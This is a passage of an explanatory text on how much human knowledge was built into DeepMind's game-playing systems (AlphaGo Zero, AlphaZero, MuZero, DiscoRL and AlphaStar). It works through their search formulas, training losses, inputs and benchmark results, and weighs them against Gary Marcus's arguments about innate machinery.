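The largest of those pieces was Monte Carlo tree search, which, as Marcus points out, nearly all Go programs of the previous decade had used. It builds a tree of positions starting from the current one. Each simulation follows the tree down to a position the program has not yet evaluated, evaluates it, and uses the result to update every move along the way.

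For each move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and *Q* is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At every step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c × P × √ΣN / (1 + N)

ΣN is the total number of simulations through all moves from that position. The constant c, which was 5 in AlphaGo, sets how much the program explores. U is a bonus for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried.

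Suppose a position has two possible moves, and 100 simulations have already passed through it:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 80 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.8 × 10 / 81 = 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.2 | 20 | 0.20 | 5 × 0.2 × 10 / 21 = 0.48 | 0.68 |

So far the simulations have followed the policy network, which gave A four times the probability of B. The two bonuses are now almost equal, but B has the better average result, so the next simulation goes to B. If the averages stay the same, B gets five simulations in a row. By then its bonus has fallen to 0.39 and A's has risen to 0.51, so the search returns to A. In a real position with 250 legal moves, the policy network narrows the search by giving most moves a very small P, so they get few simulations or none.

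When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. The simulation count is less sensitive to a few outliers than the average value is.

The only learned parts of this procedure are P and the evaluations. The rules of Go determine which position follows each move.

### AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017), kept the search and removed most of the components around it. Silver and Hassabis (2017) summarised the differences in *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on DeepMind's website. The new program used no human games, no handcrafted features and no rollouts, and one network replaced the separate policy and value networks. Given a position, this network outputs a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a number, v, which predicts the result on a scale from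 −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

The input shrank from 48 planes in AlphaGo to 17 in AlphaGo Zero. Eight planes show the player's stones in the current position and the seven before it, and eight show the opponent's. The history is necessary because Go forbids certain repetitions, which a player cannot detect from the current stones alone. The last plane shows whether Black or White is to move, which matters because White receives extra points, called *komi*, for moving second, and the board does not show them.

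The network starts with random weights. Training then repeats the following steps, which run in parallel:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself with the best network so far. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. For every position, it stores the share of simulations that went to each move, **π**, and the eventual result of the game, z, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move.
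3. Gradient descent adjusts the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

In the third step, the program reduces this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the result. If it gave a position 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second measures how far the network's move probabilities are from the search's. If the search spent 70 per cent of its simulations on one move and 30 per cent on another, while the network gave each 50 per cent, the term is 0.69. It would fall to its minimum of 0.61 if the network also gave 70 and 30 per cent. The third term is a small penalty on large weights, where θ stands for all the network's weights and c, here 0.0001, sets the size of the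 penalty. This c is unrelated to the c in the search rule.

The loop works because the search usually plays better than the network that guides it. The search corrects some of the network's mistakes by looking ahead. The network then learns to give the corrected answer straight away, which improves the next search. At first, however, the network's evaluations are arbitrary. The only reliable information comes from finished games, and the program can determine who won them because its designers supplied the rules and the scoring.

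The designers also had to keep the games varied. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chooses each move at random in proportion to **π**. Throughout training, it also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the top of the search tree, so that the search may try any legal move.

### The domain knowledge that DeepMind listed

In the methods section of the paper, Silver and colleagues listed the domain knowledge that AlphaGo Zero used. Their test was what somebody would have to replace for the program to learn a different game of the same type. Four items met it:

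1. **The rules.** The program has perfect knowledge of them. The search uses them to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score any simulation that reaches the end of a game. They also supply the legal moves in each position. A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.
2. **Tromp-Taylor scoring.** The program uses this precise version of the scoring rules in its simulations and training games. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean methods do not give a well-defined score if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. DeepMind scored the matches and evaluation games by Chinese rules.
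3. **The shape of the board.** The input is a 19 by 19 image, so the structure of the network matches the grid.
4. **Symmetry.** Rotations and reflections give each position eight equivalent versions. The program trains on all eight and shows the network a randomly chosen one whenever the search evaluates a position. Apart from komi, swapping the colours makes no difference either, so the program always describes the board from the point of view of the player to move.

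All four are part of the rules of Go or follow from them, and none is advice about how to play well. AlphaGo Zero could even fill in its own eyes, a move that is nearly always a blunder and that all earlier programs excluded.

Marcus lists five things built into the same program: tree search, convolution, the special treatment of symmetry, the rules and the structure of the board. The last three also appear on DeepMind's list. Silver and colleagues left out tree search and convolution because they counted only what is specific to Go, though they describe both elsewhere in the paper. The two sides therefore agree almost completely about what the program contained, but disagree about whether general machinery should count.

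The paper also mentions several choices that are on neither list. The network's design and training settings came from the best image-recognition systems. DeepMind tuned the search settings, such as the exploration constant, with an automatic procedure to get the best self-play results from a network trained in a preliminary run. For a longer run with a larger network, the team tuned them again using the network from the shorter run. Each run therefore started with random weights but used search settings that earlier Go training had helped to choose. A few such numbers cannot contain much Go strategy, but they are a kind of prior knowledge that the phrase "starting from random play" does not suggest.

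Marcus also counts the knowledge of the people involved. Fan Hui was one of the paper's seventeen authors, and ten of the seventeen had worked on the first AlphaGo. Their experience presumably helped them decide which parts the program could do without, though nobody can measure how much it helped.

### How AlphaGo Zero compared with its predecessors

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. The second, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives ratings from a tournament that included the 40-day version and allowed five seconds of thinking time per move. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are the versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

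| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

In the most widely reported result, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of them across many machines.

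This match is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs also differed in many other ways. Silver and colleagues tested the effect of the network's design by training four networks on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers with *residual* ones, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, raised the rating by more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. A better network could explain much of the gap between the programs, and this improvement did not depend on whether people had supplied the first games.

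AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the handcrafted features and the rollouts. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 per cent win rate expected from their 327-point rating difference. At this level, the human material was unnecessary, and it may have made Master weaker. Because Master had all three extras, the match cannot show which of them, if any, did harm.

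The team also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design purely to imitate human players. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played less like a person but judged positions better. On a set of professional games, it predicted 49.0 per cent of the moves, against 54.3 per cent for the imitation network, but it predicted the winner with a lower error, 0.177 against 0.207. The imitation network never trained by self-play, so the experiment compares learning from human games with learning from self-play and does not test how well the two work together.

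Without search during play, AlphaGo Zero's rating drops by 2,130 points, as the last row of the table shows. The network alone is still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors. The drop does not show what the network would have learned without tree search, because the search produced its training targets.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later chose some previously unknown ones over these. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. AlphaGo had received the outcome of every ladder as an input, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to work it out from experience. Removing this built-in feature delayed the learning but did not prevent it.

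### AlphaZero and the move to chess and shogi

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed more of the method's Go-specific features. Chess and shogi positions are not symmetrical, since pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero made no use of symmetry, even in Go. It also dropped the contest between new and old networks and updated one network continually. To allow for draws, it predicted the average result, with a draw counting as 0, whereas AlphaGo Zero had predicted the probability of winning.

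DeepMind used the same search settings for all three games, except that it scaled the exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues add in the final version of their paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, December 2018), that the learning-rate schedule also differed.

Other parts had to be written afresh for each game. The search needed a program for the rules, and the network needed a way to read positions and a way to express moves:

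| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 19 × 19 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Possible outputs | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |

The chess input uses 14 planes for each position, one for each of the six types of piece on each side and two for repetitions of the position. It covers the last eight positions, which makes 112 planes. Seven more cover the player's colour, the number of moves so far, castling rights and progress towards a draw under the fifty-move rule. Shogi needs more planes because it has more types of piece and players can return captured pieces to the board.

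AlphaZero represents a chess move as a starting square combined with one of 73 types of movement. Of these, 56 are moves of one to seven squares in one of eight directions, eight are knight's moves, and nine are pawn promotions to a piece other than a queen. For instance, advancing the pawn in front of the king by two squares combines the square e2 with "two squares north". The code sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

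This encoding gives the network some information about how pieces move, but AlphaZero did not depend on it. When Silver and colleagues used a plain list of all possible moves instead, training was slightly slower and the final strength was almost the same.

The AlphaZero paper lists five items of domain knowledge, one more than the AlphaGo Zero paper, although board symmetry is no longer among them. The first is that the network's structure matches the grid of the board. The second and third are the rules of the game, used in the search and in designing the network's inputs and outputs. The fourth is the typical number of legal moves, used to scale the exploration noise. The fifth is a maximum game length, after which a chess or shogi game counted as a draw.

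The network's design also suited the new games less well. Convolution suits Go because a pattern means much the same almost anywhere on the board and captures depend on neighbouring points. In chess, a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting position, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero still used the same convolutional design. Evidently, a built-in bias can be useful without matching the rules exactly, provided training can make up for the mismatch.

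AlphaZero's opponents in chess and shogi contained far more human knowledge than it did. Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time, judged positions by handcrafted measures such as pawn structure and king safety. In the *Science* version of the work, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. It won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 world-champion shogi program.

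In Go, AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues conclude that a general method can match one that exploited symmetry to get eight times as much data from the same games. AlphaZero made up for not using symmetry by training on more games. In the 2017 version of the experiment, which gave a similar result, it trained on 21 million games, compared with 4.9 million for the three-day AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind did not test AlphaZero against the stronger 40-day version.

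The method also worked for people outside DeepMind. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero that won all 20 of its games against top professional players.

AlphaZero used the same method to train a separate network for each of three games, and the shogi network used nothing the chess network had learned. Marcus stressed that each trained program could play only one game on one size of board, whereas people can move to a larger board or learn a new game from an explanation of its rules. Before AlphaZero could play a fourth game, a programmer would have had to write the rules and the encodings. DeepMind's later program MuZero did not need the rules for its search.

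## Can the rules of the game, or the learning method, be learned too?

In 2018 Marcus made two claims that DeepMind's next program tested. He wrote that the AlphaGo family had "no capacity for learning such rules or game representations" and depended on programmers to supply them. He also predicted that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need a broader set of innate machinery than either DQN or the AlphaGo family had. He thought tree search would add little in most Atari games, where short-term tactics were enough, but that Go, chess and shogi needed it because they offer so many alternatives.

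MuZero plays both kinds of game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019; published in *Nature* in December 2020). MuZero kept AlphaZero's search but replaced the hand-written rules used in that search with a neural network that learns to predict what moves lead to.

### How MuZero imagines a move

A program that predicts the consequences of actions is called a *model*. Most earlier attempts to learn a model of Atari games trained a network to predict the next screen image. This takes a lot of computing and spends most of the network's capacity on details that may not affect play. MuZero's model predicts only what the search uses. It has three parts, which the program trains together:

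- The *representation function*, h, turns recent observations into a *hidden state*, a block of numbers with no fixed meaning: s⁰ = h(observations).
- The *dynamics function*, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹).
- The *prediction function*, f, takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position: **p**, v = f(s).

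Suppose MuZero is playing Go and has a move that would capture three stones. The representation function turns the last eight board positions into a hidden state of 256 planes, each 19 by 19, or 92,416 numbers. The prediction function takes this state and might give the capturing move a probability of 0.3. To look ahead, the search code writes the move as a grid of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen point and attaches this grid to the hidden state. The dynamics function turns the result into a new hidden state, from which the prediction function predicts a new value and the opponent's likely replies.

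AlphaZero's rules program would have taken the three stones off the board at this point. MuZero has no board inside its search, so nothing removes them. If the capture matters, the dynamics function must have learned to change the numbers so that the prediction function outputs the right value.

The search repeats such steps to build a tree, and chooses between moves by nearly the same formula as AlphaZero. For Atari it also has to add up rewards along the way. If the model predicts a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and values the situation after that at 10, the path is worth

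1 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 10 = 10.94

where 0.997 is the discount. The search formula needs values between 0 and 1, and Atari scores have no common maximum. Schrittwieser and colleagues could have supplied the highest possible score for each game, but they wanted to avoid adding such knowledge. Instead, the search rescales each value by the lowest and highest values it has found in the tree so far. If these are 5 and 15, then 10.94 becomes 0.59.

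### What the model learns from

In training, the program picks a point in a recorded game, gives the representation function the observations up to that point, and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions that the agent really took. At every step it compares the model's outputs with the record:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting point and the five steps after it, and the last term is the same penalty on large weights as in AlphaGo Zero. The reward target is the actual reward from the game. The policy target is the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what came after them.

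This loss does not compare hidden states with real boards or screens, so the model may represent the game in any way that makes the three predictions accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" most useful for planning.

### How well MuZero played

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it did slightly better, although it used a smaller network to evaluate each position (16 residual blocks, compared with 20).

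On Atari, DeepMind trained a separate network for each of 57 games. The table gives scores as percentages of a human tester's, on the scale introduced with DQN. Among earlier agents, R2D2 was the best with large amounts of play and LASER was the best with small amounts, and neither used a model.

| Agent | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
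| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |

Twenty billion frames is more than ten years of continuous play. A version called MuZero Reanalyze needs fewer frames because it searches old games again with its latest network, which produces better training targets from the same experience.

The medians do not show some complete failures. MuZero scored 0 at Montezuma's Revenge and 0.4 at Venture, while R2D2 scored about 2,000 at each. The human tester outscored every program in the comparison on five of the 57 games. Looking ahead helps little in games with very rare rewards, because a model trained on the agent's own games has no examples of rewards the agent never found.

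Search during play helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its thinking time rose to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times what it used in training. It gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero did with the real rules. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off around 100 simulations. MuZero played well even when it followed only its policy network. So far, these results fit Marcus's view that tree search helps little in Atari.

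During training, however, search made a large difference in Ms. Pac-Man, the one Atari game that Schrittwieser and colleagues examined closely. Networks that trained with more simulations per move improved faster. When the team replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. That change affected more than the search, so the comparison cannot show exactly how much the search contributed. By the end of training, the policy network had probably learned most of what the search could offer, which would explain both findings.

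### What DeepMind still built in

The claim that MuZero learned "without the rules" applies only to its search, where a learned model replaced the rules that AlphaZero had used to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero still practised on a program that enforced the rules and reported the winner, just as DQN practised on an emulator.

The paper's appendices show what else came from the designers:

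- **Tree search.** People wrote the search procedure and set its constants, most of which came from AlphaZero.
- **The possible actions.** The designers listed them and chose how to encode them. A chess move takes up eight planes, including five for the type of promotion.
- **Legal moves in the current position.** The game program supplies these at the top of the tree. Deeper in the tree MuZero may consider any move, but its network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games.
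- **Taking turns.** In a two-player game, the search must treat a good position for one player as a bad one for the other. None of the three functions outputs whose turn it is, so this has to come from the search code.
- **The input.** Go and shogi positions reach the network in much the same form as in AlphaZero. For chess, DeepMind extended the history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws. A chess player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so people who knew the rules evidently chose this number.

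Atari and board games also had different settings:

| | Board games | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Discount | None | 0.997 |
| Value target | Final result | Ten rewards, then an estimate |
| Reward prediction | Not trained | Trained |
| Choice of training examples | Uniformly at random | More often where the value estimate was wrong |
| Random choice between moves | Early in each game | Throughout, but less as training goes on |

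For Atari, MuZero received 32 colour frames and the 32 actions that produced them. Like Wayfarer, it compressed large values instead of clipping rewards, but it still held each action for four frames.

### How Marcus's claims held up

Marcus was right that the AlphaGo family could not learn rules, and he limited the claim to the systems of the time. MuZero showed that a system could use tree search without this limitation, since nearly the same search worked just as well with a model learned from play. But MuZero did little to close the gap Marcus had pointed out with people, who learn new games quickly. It trained a new network for each board game, with a million updates, each on 2,048 positions.

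Marcus's prediction that a combined system would need both sets of innate machinery, and possibly more, is harder to judge, because "innate machinery" covers both general methods and knowledge of particular games. MuZero had more built-in general methods than either predecessor. Unlike DQN it had tree search, and unlike AlphaZero it had a learned model, discounting and a way to handle scores of any size. In that sense Marcus was right. But MuZero's search contained less knowledge of Go, chess and shogi than AlphaZero's, and did not need the rules of those games. By Long's proposed test, which is whether innate features are specific to a domain, MuZero was closer to the empiricist end than AlphaZero.

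The separate settings count somewhat in Marcus's favour, since people had to adapt the method to each kind of game. This is a common problem. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, a 2025 paper on a different learning system, adjusting a reinforcement-learning method's settings for a sufficiently new kind of task takes considerable expertise and computing.

### What MuZero's model represents

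MuZero's strong play does not show that its model is accurate in every situation. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft, and Breakout. They gave each model sequences of actions and compared the rewards it predicted with the actual rewards. The models predicted the next step or two well, but the errors grew with each further step and were larger for actions that the agent seldom took.

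A search can only improve on the current policy if it correctly values actions the policy would not have chosen. To test whether the learned model allows this, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network's estimates with estimates from random play inside the model. On the pole task, the search still worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. On the other two tasks, it failed completely.

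The policy network therefore has two functions in MuZero. It narrows the search, as in AlphaZero, and it keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more reliable. AlphaZero did not need the second function because its hand-written rules are as correct for strange moves as for normal ones. He and colleagues speculate that the model's main benefit may be to help the network represent policies and values, more than to look ahead. However, they did not test any board games, where MuZero gained most from looking ahead.

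In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero on 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku (a game in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins) and three Atari games. They gave each version a *decoder*, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. In the board games, the pictures were accurate for the first few imagined moves and blurred by the twentieth. In Atari they were worse from the start, and in Breakout the decoder could not show the ball even before the model had imagined a move.

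Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the system, which made the hidden states more likely to keep the information needed to reconstruct a picture. Their experiment shows that MuZero's hidden states can contain a recognisable board without much effect on its play. DeepMind's original MuZero was not trained this way, so its hidden states may have contained less of that information.

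The decoder also showed what the model predicts when a search breaks the rules. In one Gomoku search, MuZero considered placing a stone on an occupied point, and it continued past Black's win because the model had not learned that play must stop. The decoded pictures of these impossible positions were blurred, but the values were more reliable. When White also made five in a row after Black's win, the model still valued the game as a win for Black, so it had learned that the result no longer changes. Across 500 games, such values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end.

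Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. The search averages the values of many imagined positions, and in Go some of these values were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. However, while more simulations always led to stronger play in Go and Gomoku, scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

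### Learning the learning rule

MuZero learned its model of the game, but people wrote the equations it used to learn, as they had for DQN. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind replaced much of this human design with a learning rule that a computer had found by trial and error. They call the method DiscoRL.

The rule is a neural network, the *meta-network*. It receives an agent's recent actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to learn from. If an agent chooses "left" with a probability of 50 per cent and the meta-network sets a target of 60 per cent, gradient descent moves that probability towards 60 per cent. The agent also outputs extra numbers to which the designers gave no meaning. The meta-network sets targets for these as well, so it can determine what the agent learns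 to predict.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, the program trains many agents at once, each on its own game, and measures how much reward they earn after following the targets. It then calculates how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have affected that reward, and adjusts the weights to increase it. After this process, called *discovery*, the weights stay fixed and the meta-network can train new agents on other games.

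DeepMind discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games. It then tested the rule on two collections of games not used in its discovery: ProcGen, whose levels a program generates at random, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. It discovered a second rule, Disco103, on all three collections together, and tested both rules on three further games, including the dungeon game NetHack. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules beat or rivalled the best hand-designed methods on several benchmarks, and improved as the number and variety of games used for discovery grew. Some of the numbers without assigned meanings came to predict useful things, such as large rewards in the near future.

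The designers still supplied a good deal, including the choice of games and the procedure that improves the meta-network. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026), an independent study of Disco103, lists other parts they supplied: a fixed network layout, a memory of past experience, a conventional value function alongside the numbers that have no assigned meaning, and a hand-written formula that compresses large values. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's chip cores.

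For a new agent, the discovered rule is prior knowledge, but it is not built in, because it came from other agents' experience rather than from a designer. Marcus anticipated a similar case when he discussed the argument that evolution is just a slower form of learning. He replied that evolution produces creatures with prior knowledge and is not a substitute for that knowledge. Disco103 fits that description well, since an agent that learns with it does not start as a blank slate. But it also shows that useful prior knowledge need not come from human insight into the problem, which weakens the case for having people design it.

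Disco103 learned to cope with rewards of different sizes, a problem that DQN's designers had solved by clipping the rewards. The rule keeps a memory of an agent's training so far. Luo tested the rule on a simple game of catching a falling ball, with all rewards multiplied by a constant. Agents learned to play well with multipliers anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, this range shrank to 1 to 1,000. On a test where the reward comes only after a long series of correct moves, Disco103 did no better than DQN, reliably solving it only up to the same length.

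People also designed every game that DeepMind used for discovery. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) instead generated games from random neural networks, which determined both the effects of actions and the rewards. Human choices still shaped these games. Half of each reward depended on matching a randomly generated strategy, which gave agents feedback at every step, and Gaspard kept only games that a version of DQN could learn. Gaspard then trained a new meta-network on 16 of the games and tested it on six human-designed tasks. The agents were small and had only 4 million steps to learn each task. In the Atari games, they read the console's memory instead of the screen.

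| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The rule had learned something from random games that carried over, since it averaged higher than the untrained rule on all six tasks. But DQN, whose learning rule people had designed more than a decade earlier, beat it on every one. DQN also beat Disco103 on four of the six. DeepMind had discovered Disco103 using larger agents that learned from images for much longer, so these scores are little evidence of its best performance. They do show that a discovered rule can lose its advantage under conditions different from those in which it was discovered. Gaspard used less than 1 per cent of the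 experience used to discover Disco57, and it is unknown whether more would close the gap.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several other ways to find learning rules, including simulated evolution and language models that propose new rules as computer code. DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on language models, to find learning algorithms for games with hidden information (*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*). Language models learn from text that people wrote, including research on learning algorithms, so this approach starts with far more human knowledge than a meta-network with random weights.

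## What was built into AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent?

DeepMind developed AlphaStar in the same years as AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, which learned without records of human play. AlphaStar, however, learned from nearly a million human games and used no search. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the finished system. DeepMind returned to human games because StarCraft II is much harder than Go to learn by trial and error.

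### A war game without turns

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game made by Blizzard. In a standard match, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to produce more units and buildings and to develop new technologies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players have to run an economy and direct up to hundreds of units at the same time.

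Go players see the whole board, but StarCraft players see only the enemy units that their own units can see, so they have to scout. The game runs in real time, without pauses to think. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and the agent learns only at the end whether it played well. At each step, AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions, compared with about 250 legal moves in a typical Go position. StarCraft also has no single best strategy. As in rock-paper-scissors, a plan that beats one opponent can lose to another.

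*StarCraft II* (2017) introduced DeepMind and Blizzard's software for training agents on the game. It reported that the best standard reinforcement learning agents of the time could not learn to beat the easiest built-in opponent in a full game.

By December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch (who normally played Zerg) and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) explains that this version played only Protoss, on one map. It also received details of every visible unit at once, whereas people have to move a camera around the map. An early prototype that used a camera, trained for seven days, lost a further game to Komincz. The version in the *Nature* paper used a camera and could play all three races.

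### What AlphaStar observed

AlphaStar received a list of up to 512 objects directly from the game's software, whereas DQN received pixels and had to learn what an enemy ship looked like. Each entry in the list gave the object's type, owner, position and health, along with details such as whether it was armoured or how much cargo it carried. A second input was a map of 128 by 128 cells that showed the height of the ground, the areas currently in view, and where units could walk and players could build. The agent also received its resources, its upgrades and the time.

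The software withheld what a human player could not know, such as the position of unscouted units. For enemy units outside the camera view, it gave only the owner, the position and a "display type", which marked, for example, a remembered snapshot of a building now out of sight. But Vinyals and colleagues note that the list included some facts that people have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades and the time before a unit can attack again.

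An AlphaStar action also had a fixed format. It specified what to do, from several hundred types of action, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. No network could have a separate output for each of 10²⁶ combinations, so AlphaStar made one choice at a time, each depending on the choices before it. In simplified form:

P(action) = P(what) × P(when | what) × P(who | what, when) × P(where | what, when, who)

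If the network gives "attack" a probability of 0.5, and its next three choices have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the whole action has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004.

### The network and its limits

The network contained several components that suited this kind of input and output:

- A *transformer* processed the list of objects. It uses *attention*, in which the description of each object is combined with information from the other objects, weighted by their relevance. A unit's prospects depend on what is near it, for instance.
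- *Scatter connections* placed each object's description at its position on the map, which joined the list to the grid.
- A *long short-term memory*, a type of recurrent layer, let the agent keep track of what its scouts had found.
- A *pointer network* selected units from the list. An ordinary output layer has a fixed number of options, but the number of units changes throughout a game.

Vinyals and colleagues tested most of these components on networks trained only to imitate human players. A basic network won none of its games against "Elite", a built-in opponent roughly as good as an average human player. Letting the network choose its own delays raised the win rate to 7 per cent, and the rate then rose to 36 per cent with the pointer network, 71 per cent with the transformer and 87 per cent with scatter connections. None of these components contains a fact about StarCraft, and all would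 work in other domains with lists and maps. But the team chose and tuned them by how well the networks learned from human games, so those games influenced the design as well as the training.

The designers also restricted AlphaStar so that its matches against people would be fair. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. In matches it reacted to each observation after about 110 milliseconds, and it chose to wait another 370 milliseconds on average between observations. Professional players and Blizzard employees helped set these conditions, and Wünsch, who had joined the project and co-wrote the paper, approved them.

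In a smaller experiment, the limit on actions made AlphaStar agents stronger, raising their Elo rating from 1,392 to 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent free to act faster learns to perfect its control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. Removing the camera, by contrast, raised the imitation network's win rate against Elite from 87 to 96 per cent.

### Learning without search

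During a match, AlphaStar carried out the actions its network produced, without tree search or a simulator for trying out continuations. Search needs a model of what will happen next, and Vinyals and colleagues preferred to avoid the errors of an imperfect model. AlphaStar used the game software only to practise, with 16,000 matches running at once for each agent in training.

The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. AlphaStar was an actor-critic, like the agent Hessel and colleagues used to test DQN's heuristics. Two features of its training made a large difference in tests against fixed opponents.

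One built-in feature was extra information for the value function, which during training also received the opponent's view of the game. If an attack fails because of a hidden army, a value function with information about that army can rate the position as bad before the attack. The average win rate was 82 per cent with this information and 22 per cent without it. AlphaStar did not need its value function in matches, so it gained no unfair view of the game.

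The other was a rule called the *upgoing policy update*, which reduced the blame that good actions receive for later mistakes. If an agent builds a well-chosen army and then wastes it, the result makes building the army look like a bad decision. The new rule uses what actually happened in the game only while the agent's actions are at least as good as expected. From the first poor action onwards, it uses the value function's estimate instead. The rule raised the average win rate from 73 to 82 per cent.

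### How AlphaStar used human games

Before any reinforcement learning, each agent learned to imitate people. DeepMind used 971,000 replays (records of complete games) from players in the top 22 per cent of Blizzard's rankings. At each step, the network predicted the human player's action. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87 to 96 per cent in games between Protoss players.

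AlphaGo had started in much the same way. AlphaStar, however, also used human games throughout its reinforcement learning, in two ways.

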